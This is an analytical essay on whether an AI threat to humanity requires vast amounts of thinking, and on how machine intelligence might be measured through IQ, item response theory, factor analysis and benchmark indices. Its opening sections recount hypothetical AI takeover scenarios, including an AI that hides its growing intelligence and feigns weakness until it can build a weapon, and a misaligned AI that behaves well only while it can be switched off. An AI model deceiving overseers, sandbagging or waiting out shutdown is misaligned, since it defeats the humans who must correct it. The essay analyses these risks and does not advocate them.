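# How much intelligence an AI would need to threaten humanity, and how such intelligence could be measured

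## The claim and the premises it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing a program, proving a theorem or planning an experiment. Almost since the first computers were built, some computer scientists, including the AI pioneers Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky, have worried that a machine might one day outthink people so thoroughly that they could no longer control it. Many researchers now think such a machine could cause human extinction.

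Some sceptics think an AI that could threaten humanity is a long way off. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that AI firms are not very close to building such a system, but concedes that most of the industry disagrees. Other sceptics accept that such an AI is possible, but think it would have to do an enormous amount of thinking to threaten human survival, equivalent to many brilliant minds working for many years. They argue that no computer anyone is likely to build could do that much thinking quickly enough to matter.

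Put like that, the claim sounds like a calculation, which is a good part of its appeal. The calculation would need a unit of intelligence, a figure for how much the catastrophe would require, and a figure for how much AI could supply. The usual informal versions give none of these.

### What the words mean

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) gives as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is not a superintelligence because it can only play Go.

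Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly cleverer, roughly as a human is cleverer than a chimpanzee. Speed and numbers convert easily into years of work, but nobody has a comparable way to convert quality. For speed, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a human would do a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds, and would live through the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in 20.9 hours.

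A *misaligned system* is an AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). Developers train an AI to make cake, but a fault in the training gives it a different goal, which is to produce a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake is a 94% match for that arrangement, and some bizarre crystal is a 99.9% match. The AI would be smart to keep making cake as long as people could still switch it off.

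An *existential threat* is a real prospect of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe the danger of an AI takeover as the danger that an AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The claim about enormous amounts of thinking concerns only the ability. A sceptic can accept that an AI is misaligned and still hold that it is not capable of overpowering humanity.

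Today's leading AI systems are *models*, very large collections of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers find these numbers by *training*, in which a computer processes huge quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. *Running* the finished model on a task takes far less computing power than training it did. Because the numbers are stored in a file, an operator can load them onto as many machines as the budget allows. Each running instance is a *copy*. Alexander relays a resulting worry that a developer with enough computing power to train a certain AI can run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that an operator can duplicate a system's memory along with its code, so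 a new copy starts with everything the original learned on the job.

### An amount of thinking, or a level of ability

The claim most often comes up in passing, during arguments about something else. In the comments on Alexander's 2023 essay, one reader cited a parable in which a civilisation of geniuses has vast stretches of time to think. Another asked what hardware could do the work of "a billion geniuses for a billion years" in thirty minutes. According to a further comment about energy, simulating a civilisation of geniuses would take resources that could keep everyone on Earth in abundance for about a thousand years, even if computers were a thousand times as efficient as the brain. The commenter gave no calculation for this objection, which compares the amount of thinking required with the hardware available to do it.

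Alexander's own best-known illustration has a different shape. In the 2022 post he was summarising a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. Alexander supposes an AI that is bent on destroying humanity and whose IQ doubles every six months. It stands at IQ 200 and suspects that a weapon able to kill everyone would take IQ 800. Its best plan is to lie low for a year, which is two doublings, and to pretend in the meantime to be less intelligent than it is. Alexander's point was that progress could look slow from outside until very late. He offered no evidence for 800, and the figure is a prop in a story. (What an IQ score measures, and whether 800 could mean anything, is a separate question.)

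In the story, the AI must reach a certain level of intelligence to build the weapon. It spends its year becoming cleverer, and nothing suggests that it could have built the weapon at IQ 200 by thinking for four times as long. Other writers also describe the intelligence required as a level. In *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong asks how hard it would be to make an AI of IQ 300 or IQ 3000.

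The 2023 essay treats intelligence both as a level and as an amount. Alexander thinks that a "world-killer" would have to invent superweapons entirely on its own under hostile conditions, and that even Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann was not clever enough for that, so the attack requires a higher level of intelligence. He describes the defence in terms of amount, imagining millions of AIs, each as clever as Einstein, working for centuries of subjective time on keeping later AIs aligned. He nevertheless puts the chance that AI kills everyone at around a third.

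### The unit and the four premises

Testing the claim requires defining what the sceptic is counting. There appears to be no published definition of a unit for it, so the term *intelligence-year* is a reconstruction, modelled on the person-year that managers use to measure labour. One intelligence-year is the thinking that one mind of a stated ability does in one year at human speed. Ten copies of that mind running at twice human speed for six months supply ten intelligence-years. The ability must be stated because a year of Einstein's thinking is not equivalent to a year of an average person's. The *labour requirement* of a route to catastrophe is the number of intelligence-years it would take.

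Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. That is at least 100,000 expert-years. This is the closest thing in print to an estimate of how much thinking a catastrophe would take, but they use it to define superintelligence and don't estimate what a catastrophe would require.

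With the unit in hand, the argument comes out as four premises:

1. Intelligence is a quantity, of which a mind has more or less.
2. That quantity multiplied by time gives an amount of work.
3. An existential threat takes a certain amount of this work.
4. The amount is very large compared with what AI could supply.

If all four hold, no AI will threaten human survival within any period worth planning for.

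Not everyone who worries about AI accepts that intelligence is a quantity. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith uses the word for a "loose cluster" of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and experimenting, and adds that very little will rest on the term. His case for concern about AI disempowering humanity requires only that an artificial system could do many of these things much better than people can. The sceptic's calculation requires more, because it multiplies intelligence as a single quantity, and a loose cluster of abilities has no single size to multiply.

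Multiplying by time has more support, including from some people worried about AI. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes "cognitive labor" that one can buy with more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. If engineers at human speed take a year and a half to double the number of transistors on a chip, he sees no reason why minds a million times as fast should take as long. A year and a half divided by a million is under a minute. But Alexander, who reports the argument, remarks that at such speeds the other inputs would be the main limit, since a factory does not run faster because its engineers think faster.

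Greater numbers also don't always make up for lower ability. Alexander supposes that the mathematician Terence Tao has an IQ of 200, and says his advantage over a mathematician of IQ 100 is "complete". If so, perhaps no number of ordinary mathematicians could match Tao. This weakens the sceptics' case and the case for alarm about equally. Even if a task would take ordinary people a huge number of years of thinking, we can infer little about how long a much cleverer mind would need. And a huge number of copies of an AI of ordinary ability might never finish the task.

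The premise that a catastrophe takes a certain amount of work implies that it happens once the work is done. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (John Sotos, 2021) instead models catastrophe as a matter of chance. If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of bringing civilisation down, civilisation's median lifespan is 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, it is 23 years. In this model, a superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous as one biologist adds as much risk as a hundred more biologists, which hardly changes the median lifespan.

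These assumptions imply that 3,000 biologists working for 231 years, or roughly 700,000 expert-years, would give an even chance of collapse. The lottery therefore yields an amount of work, but only as an average, since the disaster can come in the first year. The result also depends on a probability that Sotos assumes and does not measure. When he raises the superintelligence's chance of causing a collapse to 5% a year, to be generous, it adds as much risk as 50,000 biologists. By the same reasoning, adding it to the world with 3,000 biologists cuts civilization's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13.

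### Large beside human history, or large beside an AI fleet

The remaining term, "very large", could describe an amount of thinking greater than people have ever done, or one that is large compared with what an AI fleet could do, meaning all the copies that someone could run at once. Only the comparison with the fleet supports the sceptic's conclusion, but it is easy to confuse the two because an amount far beyond anything in human history feels impossible.

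A fleet of 100 million AI copies would be somewhat smaller than the one in the worry that Alexander relays. If every copy thought at human speed, the fleet would need very different lengths of time to do the amounts of thinking mentioned so far.

| Amount of thinking | Intelligence-years | Time for 100 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 experts for ten years (low end of the bar in Genewein and colleagues) | 100,000 | about 9 hours |
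| A million Einsteins for a century (low end of the defence in Alexander) | 100 million | 1 year |
| A billion geniuses for a billion years | a billion billion | 10 billion years |

The arithmetic rests on two assumptions that favor the fleet: that each copy has the ability in question (an expert's, Einstein's or a genius's) and that the work divides among the copies without loss. None of these amounts is an estimate of what a catastrophe would take.

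The hundred million Einstein-years in the middle row is far more thinking of that quality than humanity has ever done. Einstein lived to 76, so he supplied at most 76 Einstein-years, and history has produced few people like him. Yet the fleet gets through a hundred million in twelve months, so a sceptic who proved that a catastrophe needs that much Einstein-level thinking would have shown very little about safety. Proving that it needs a billion billion years would give the sceptic a strong case, at least against a fleet of this size.

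However, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) has been growing about tenfold a year. Another decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. If all of the increase went into running more copies of the same model, the fleet in the table would complete even the billion billion intelligence-years in a single year. That is a very long extrapolation, and the DeepMind researchers doubt parts of it because investment may not keep rising and more advanced models may use up much of the gain. On their more cautious figure, spending stays flat and the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold a year. The same budget would then buy about a million times as many copies after ten years, and that fleet would need ten thousand years to do the work. A sceptic who calls the requirement too large therefore needs to specify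 a year and a budget.

A better reply for the sceptic is that a misaligned system would not have the whole fleet. Alexander stresses that a world-killer must work in secret, while the AIs on the human side get all the computing power, data and experiments they ask for. An attacker with a thousandth of the 100 million copies would need a thousand years for the Einstein job, and the defenders would have finished theirs in the first year. This reply holds only if the defenders are aligned. In Alexander's pessimistic case, some or all of them are misaligned and waiting to act, so the attacker could have most of the fleet.

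## What an IQ score measures and where it runs out

An IQ score is a person's rank in a population, so no score can represent a rank above the top person's. People who put a number on a machine's intelligence still usually use IQ. The AI in Alexander's story needs an IQ of 800 to build its weapon, and the LessWrong contributor asks about IQ 300 and IQ 3000.

### A rank turned into a number

Modern tests report a *deviation IQ*, which states a person's rank on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The publisher of a test first gives the questions to a sample of people, the *norm group*, and ranks them by how well they do. It then assumes that intelligence follows a bell curve, and finds the point on the curve that has the same share of people below it. The formula is

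IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Somebody who does better than 84% of the norm group is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115. Somebody who does better than 97.7% gets 130.

An IQ of 100 therefore doesn't represent a fixed level of performance. In the 1980s, political scientist James Flynn showed that people in many countries were getting better at IQ tests, by about three points a decade. Publishers respond by testing a new norm group and setting its average back to 100, so a person who performs like the average American of 1950 would score well below 100 on today's norms. Scores also depend on which population the publisher chooses. If a publisher counted 100 million clever AI copies as part of the population, every human's IQ would fall slightly, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

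### Why "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on this scale

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what one can legitimately do with their numbers. On an *ordinal scale*, only the order has meaning. Geologists rank minerals by which one scratches which, giving diamond a 10 and corundum a 9, although diamond is several times as hard. On an *interval scale*, differences also have meaning. Warming a room from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming it from 15 to 20, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes. On a *ratio scale*, such as weight in kilograms, zero means none of the thing, and "twice as much" makes sense only on this kind of scale.

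IQ scores are based on ranks, so they form an ordinal scale. They look evenly spaced because the test's publisher chose to fit them to a bell curve. Even if the spacing were real, the scale would have no true zero, since 100 is a convenient number assigned to the average.

The IQ of Alexander's AI doubles every six months, from 200 to 400 to 800, but only because of that convention. If publishers had set the average at 0 and counted in standard deviations, the same AI's score would go from 6.7 to 20 to 46.7, first tripling and then growing by a factor of 2.3. The doubling therefore doesn't measure how fast the AI is improving.

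The sceptic has the same problem, because multiplying intelligence by time requires a ratio scale. Two years of work at IQ 150 and three years at IQ 100 both come to 300 "IQ-years", but there is no reason to think they are the same amount of thinking. An intelligence-year avoids this by holding ability fixed and counting only minds and years, which both have a true zero. But it can't be used to compare minds of different ability.

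### Where the people run out

If the bell curve holds exactly, each score corresponds to a rarity. The last column below assumes a world population of 8.2 billion.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | One person in | People alive at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 44 | 187 million |
| 145 | 3 | 741 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 31,600 | 260,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 3.5 million | 2,400 |
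| 195 | 6.33 | 8 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 76 billion | probably none |

Fewer than one person in the world's current population would be expected to have an IQ above about 195. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and only one or two of them would be expected to reach IQ 200. IQ 300 corresponds to one person in 10^40 (a one followed by 40 zeros). Alexander's 800 corresponds to one in 10^475 and IQ 1000 to one in 10^784, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. These figures can be calculated from the formula, but nobody could hold the ranks they describe. A machine that did better than every human would be above the top of the scale, and deviation IQ could not show how far above.

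In practice, IQ tests run out of data at much lower scores than they would if publishers tested all eight billion people. For the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used IQ tests, the publisher tested 2,200 Americans, with no more than 200 in any age group. On average, a group of 200 would include only 0.27 people with an IQ above 145, so a score of 160 on such a test is mostly an extrapolation along the assumed bell curve.

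Some enthusiasts have tried to raise the ceiling with harder questions. Ronald Hoeflin's Mega Test has 48 of them, and Hoeflin put its ceiling at 190 or more, according to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*. Ten correct answers are enough for an IQ of 133. Before the magazine *Omni* published the test, more than 150 members of high-IQ societies took it in a trial meant to show that members of the more exclusive societies did better. A group of that size can show such a difference, but it is too small to determine which test result corresponds to an IQ of 190, which should occur once in a billion people.

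The curve itself is also open to doubt. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, notes that averages of many independent quantities tend towards a bell shape whatever the quantities are. An IQ score is an average over different kinds of question, so the averaging may partly explain the curve's shape. Small departures from the curve would hardly matter near 100, but they could change the estimated rarity of a one-in-a-billion score by a large factor.

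### Attempts to extend the scale

An older definition of IQ has no such ceiling in theory. Early testers divided a child's *mental age*, the age at which the average child does equally well, by the child's actual age, and multiplied by 100. A six-year-old who performs like an average nine-year-old has an IQ of 150. Many of the famous very high scores come from this formula. *Guinness World Records* listed the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant at 228, based on a test she took as a child. If 228 were a deviation IQ, fewer than one person in 100 million billion would score that high.

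Under this definition, a six-year-old with an IQ of 300 performs like an average 18-year-old, which is at least imaginable. A 12-year-old with the same IQ would perform like an average 36-year-old, but average scores stop rising in early adulthood, so a mental age of 36 doesn't correspond to a distinct level of performance. The definition doesn't work for a machine, because there is no sensible way to choose its actual age and no age at which the average person performs at a superhuman level.

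A more promising defence of "IQ 1000" is that a machine's IQ could lie far outside the human range, just as a machine's speed can. Suppose runners had a speed quotient with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If their average speed is 5 metres per second and the standard deviation is 1 metre per second, a sprinter at 12 metres per second has a speed quotient of 205, and a car at 50 metres per second has one of 775. No human runner has a speed quotient of 775, but the number still correctly places the car 45 standard deviations above the average runner.

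The comparison shows that a scale can extend beyond the population that supplied its mean and standard deviation. It also shows how badly the bell curve can mislead, since on these figures only about one person in 780 billion should be as fast as the sprinter, and Usain Bolt has run that fast. But the speed quotient works because we can measure the car's speed in metres per second without comparing it with any runner's. Even then, the quotient isn't a ratio scale, since the car is ten times as fast as the average runner but its quotient is only 7.75 times as high. To extend IQ in the same way, we would need a unit of intelligence that doesn't depend on comparing people with each other.

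Some parts of IQ tests do have a natural unit. One common task is to repeat a string of digits, and adults manage about seven. If the standard deviation is 1.5 digits, a phone that can store a million digits has a "digit-span quotient" of about ten million, but it isn't a superintelligence. Digit span is useful in an IQ test because people who remember more digits also tend to reason better, a correlation that doesn't extend to phones.

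### Item response theory

The best candidate for a unit comes from *item response theory*, a statistical model that places test-takers and questions on one scale by the chance of a correct answer. In a common version, the chance that a person answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, the chance rises to 73% for a person one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a person two units above it. Statisticians estimate θ, b and a together from a large table of who got which questions right.

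The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed the simplest version, in which a is the same for every question. Each extra unit of ability then multiplies a person's odds of answering correctly by the same factor, whatever the question and whatever their starting ability. The claim that Rasch scores have equal intervals is based on this property.

Two major IQ tests report such scores alongside the usual IQ. The Woodcock-Johnson tests have W scores, and the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet has "change-sensitive scores". Both set 500 as the level of an average ten-year-old. On the W scale, each ten-point increase triples the odds of answering a question correctly. A child whose score matches a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, a child ten points higher has a 75% chance, and a child twenty points higher has a 90% chance. Psychologists use these scores to track growth,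 which ordinary IQ doesn't show because it compares each child with others of the same age.

A very high W score has a meaning that IQ 1000 lacks. An AI at W 1000 would have odds of about 7 × 10^23 to 1 of correctly answering a question that an average ten-year-old gets right half the time. Testing this prediction directly would take more questions than anyone could ask. A practical test needs questions with a difficulty near 1000, but testers normally determine a question's difficulty by seeing who can solve it. If every human fails, they learn only that the question is very hard. They could instead give the questions to AI systems, and link the new questions to the old ones through systems that solve some of both. This assumes that a single ability governs success on all the questions, for machines as well as people.

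Rasch's model gives "twice as intelligent" a possible meaning. In *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests* (1960), he defined the odds of answering a question correctly as the person's ability divided by the question's difficulty, so a person with twice the ability has twice the odds on every question. Doubling ability adds only 6.3 points on the W scale. People who imagine a mind twice as intelligent as Einstein's may not mean this, and such a mind wouldn't necessarily do the work of two Einsteins.

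Critics also doubt that the equal intervals reflect anything real about minds. Joel Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that psychologists have assumed that abilities are quantities without testing the assumption. The mathematics gives him some support. If we replaced every ability by its cube and changed the formula to match, the new scale would predict exactly the same answers but space people differently. Rasch's spacing is the simplest, which is a reason to use it, but test results can't show that it is the true spacing. So item response theory can probably extend a scale somewhat beyond the best humans, but it can't provide the ratio scale of intelligence that the sceptic's multiplication requires.

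### What higher scores predict among people

Even a ranking can be useful if a higher rank goes with greater achievement. Some people think intelligence stops mattering above a certain level, perhaps IQ 120. If that were right, there would be little reason to fear a machine with a much higher score.

The best evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary tests are too easy to distinguish among the most able 12-year-olds, so Stanley gave them the SAT, an American college entrance exam for 17- and 18-year-olds. Their scores varied widely. His successors have followed several thousand of the children into middle age.

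Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, tracked 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1% by age 13. More than 25 years later, those with higher total scores had accomplished more. The balance between their mathematical and verbal scores, which a single total doesn't show, predicted what kind of thing they accomplished. Patents were more common among those stronger in math, and novels among those with stronger verbal scores.

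Differences in people's highest degrees can't explain the whole difference between higher and lower scorers. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), the same three researchers grouped 1,586 of the participants by highest degree. Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Family background and the quality of the university might still explain some of the difference.

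Other follow-ups tracked people with even higher scores. Harrison Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, studied 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning, equivalent to an IQ of about 156. By age 38, 44% had doctorates. Matthew Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, found similar results for 259 equally able people from a separate programme at Duke University. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

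These results are evidence against a ceiling at IQ 120 or anywhere else in the range studied. They don't extend much beyond the one-in-10,000 level of ability, so they are weak evidence about minds above the human range. They also show how many people in each group achieved something, not how long a given piece of work took, so we can't use them to work out how many years of thinking at IQ 130 would replace one year at IQ 160. 91% of the Duke group had no patent, so a very high score is far from a guarantee of even a fairly ordinary invention.

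### IQ tests given to machines

Today's AI models can take IQ tests, and the best-known scores come from TrackingAI, a website by the writer Maxim Lott that questions chatbots every day. Its public benchmark is an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, describes the method. The test has 35 visual puzzles. Models that can process images get the original pictures, and the others get a description in words. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask it the same question up to ten times, and it scores the latest answer.

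Because the Mensa puzzles are public, a model may have seen them in training. Lott therefore wrote new questions and kept them off the internet, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, scored 136 on the Mensa test and 116 on the unpublished questions, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. Both scores are averages over seven runs, given without margins of error. Familiarity with the Mensa puzzles could explain the 20-point gap, but so could a difference in the type of question.

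Scores on the unpublished questions have since caught up. In July 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 130, as the Taiwanese news site ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports. An IQ of 136 would put a person in the top 1%. The questions were never online, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the gain of 20 points in fifteen months. The gain is good evidence that the models have become much better at puzzles of this kind.

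It is much weaker evidence that they have the general intelligence of a person with an IQ of 136. One reason is how much the scores depend on the form of the questions. These are results on the Mensa test from April 2026, as listed in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?*, an article from a Turkish business newspaper:

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
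| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus scores in the top 3% of humans when it gets the puzzles as text and in the bottom eighth when it gets them as images. GPT-5.4 Pro tied for first place on images but came last on text, where it scored 72 points lower. Such a gap would be extraordinary in a person, and no psychologist would average the two results and call it an IQ. Some of the low scores may be technical failures. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 73 on the public test and 130 on the unpublished one, whereas memorisation would have made the public score higher.

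The test is also close to the limit of what it can measure. Mensa Norway gives human test-takers scores between 85 and 145, and CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports a score already above that range. A model that solves all 35 puzzles would get the same score whether it was slightly or vastly better than the best humans. This ceiling is also an obstacle to estimating how many IQ points more computing power adds.

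Models score very unevenly on broader tests. Sherif Abdelkarim, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues gave 18 older models a set of IQ tests from 1996, with 14 types of question. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports that the top models scored about 125 on text and about 103 on visual questions. Every model scored zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern, and none got more than 20% right on puzzles about a missing number. Newer models may well do better, but in these tests an above-average overall score didn't rule out complete failure at tasks that many people find easy.

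Psychologists can infer a lot about a person from a few puzzles because different mental abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at completing patterns is usually better than average at learning a job or understanding a contract. Whether a machine's abilities go together in the same way is an open question, and until it is answered, a machine's score on pattern completion is mainly a measure of pattern completion. Vocabulary tests have a similar weakness. A large vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in people who have all heard roughly the same amount of language, but a model trained on much of the internet has seen nearly every word many times.

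In *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests*, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe (2003) described a simple program of about 960 lines that recognised a few common question types, such as number sequences and missing letters. For types it couldn't handle, they credited it with the average score from random guessing. Although the program could do nothing except answer test questions, it scored above the human average of 100 on some tests.

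Today's models can do much more than that program, so the comparison is limited. Still, several critics think giving models human tests does more harm than good. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that media reports of AI systems' IQ scores ignore the differences between humans and machines and mislead the public. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) likewise calls it fundamentally misleading to benchmark AI with tests of human ability. This criticism seems too strong for comparisons between models, where the unpublished questions do track real improvement, but it is fair when applied to claims that a model has reached a certain human IQ and needs a certain number of additional points to become dangerous.

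## Whether a machine's intelligence is one quantity

A single IQ score is informative about a person because human abilities tend to be correlated. If an AI's abilities aren't, no single figure can represent its intelligence, and the sceptic's first premise, that intelligence is a quantity, is doubtful.

### The general factor in people

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if the tests look unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that a single *general factor*, or g, explains the pattern.

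Factor analysis is a family of methods for extracting what a set of tests have in common. In a simple version, a statistician looks for the weighted total of the scores that accounts for the most variation among people. If there were ten tests with nothing in common, the best total would account for 10% of the variation, and if every pair of them correlated at 0.5, it would account for 55%. In real studies, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%, so at least half the variation comes from narrower abilities and chance.

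Test scores can correlate even if the brain has no single capacity called general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces one alternative explanation to Godfrey Thomson, who argued in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of small processes. Suppose a mind has 1,000 independent skills and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, enough to produce a correlation of 0.5, although no skill is general. Tests may also correlate because abilities help each other grow, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

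If Spearman was right, g might be something like the power of an engine, and it would at least make sense to ask how much work it could do in a year. On the other accounts, g is more like a cost-of-living index, which usefully summarizes many prices but doesn't cause them.

### The same analysis for AI models

AI researchers compare models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If we treat each benchmark as a mental test and each model as a person, we can do the same analysis. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository, removed those too similar to others, and compared the remaining 591 on twelve tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

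The models' general factor was therefore stronger than people's. Some of the difference comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them hundreds or thousands of questions, which removes most of the luck from their scores. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also had no tests of spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests tends to produce a stronger general factor. They called what they found "artificial general ability", because the models might have acquired a lot of knowledge without being intelligent.

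Later analyses give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one that explains almost 70% of the variation, along with up to two smaller factors. An early analysis of 29 models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with word prediction, so the factors were far from independent.

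| Who took the tests | Number of tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| People (typical studies) | varies | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) | 10 | 75% |
| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, adjusted for release date (Krakauer) | 5 | 77% |

The methods differ somewhat, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

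The last row matters because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. If you gave tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and long jump to children aged four to sixteen, you would also find a strong general factor, and it would mostly reflect age. Krakauer adjusted for this by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict, and the general factor shrank but did not disappear. The adjustment probably doesn't go far enough, because two models released on the same day can differ enormously in how much computing power and data went into them, and the bigger one will usually be better at nearly everything. So the general factor in AI may largely measure how much developers spent. That would make it a poor candidate for a single mental capacity, but it would not make AI less worrying, since more spending would still raise many abilities at once.

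Krakauer thinks the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. That was when developers began releasing *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer says the 64% figure, which comes from so few models, can't confirm a second factor.

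He also finds that once he removes the general factor, the remaining correlations are mostly negative and average −0.24, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialisation. However, removing the shared part of five tests that contribute about equally forces the average remaining correlation to be near −0.25, whether or not the models specialise. Better evidence of specialisation is that scores on hard mathematics and hard science questions still correlate positively after the adjustment, as do scores on programming and simple arithmetic problems.

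### One score from 41 benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Because the correlation across categories was nearly as high as the correlation within them, Epoch built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it.

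Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the method, which is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch uses a table of results to estimate each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). The table has many gaps, but Epoch can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark by using other models that share benchmarks with each of them. It can therefore place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale, even if the newer one gets nearly full marks on every benchmark the older one was tested on.

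The results determine only how far apart the models are, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. The best score was 136.6 in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, and 142.7 that December. Since then Epoch has measured a steady rise of about 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167.

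Two benchmarks that Epoch uses as examples help explain what these points mean. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI is a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but different slopes.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | 85% | 99% |

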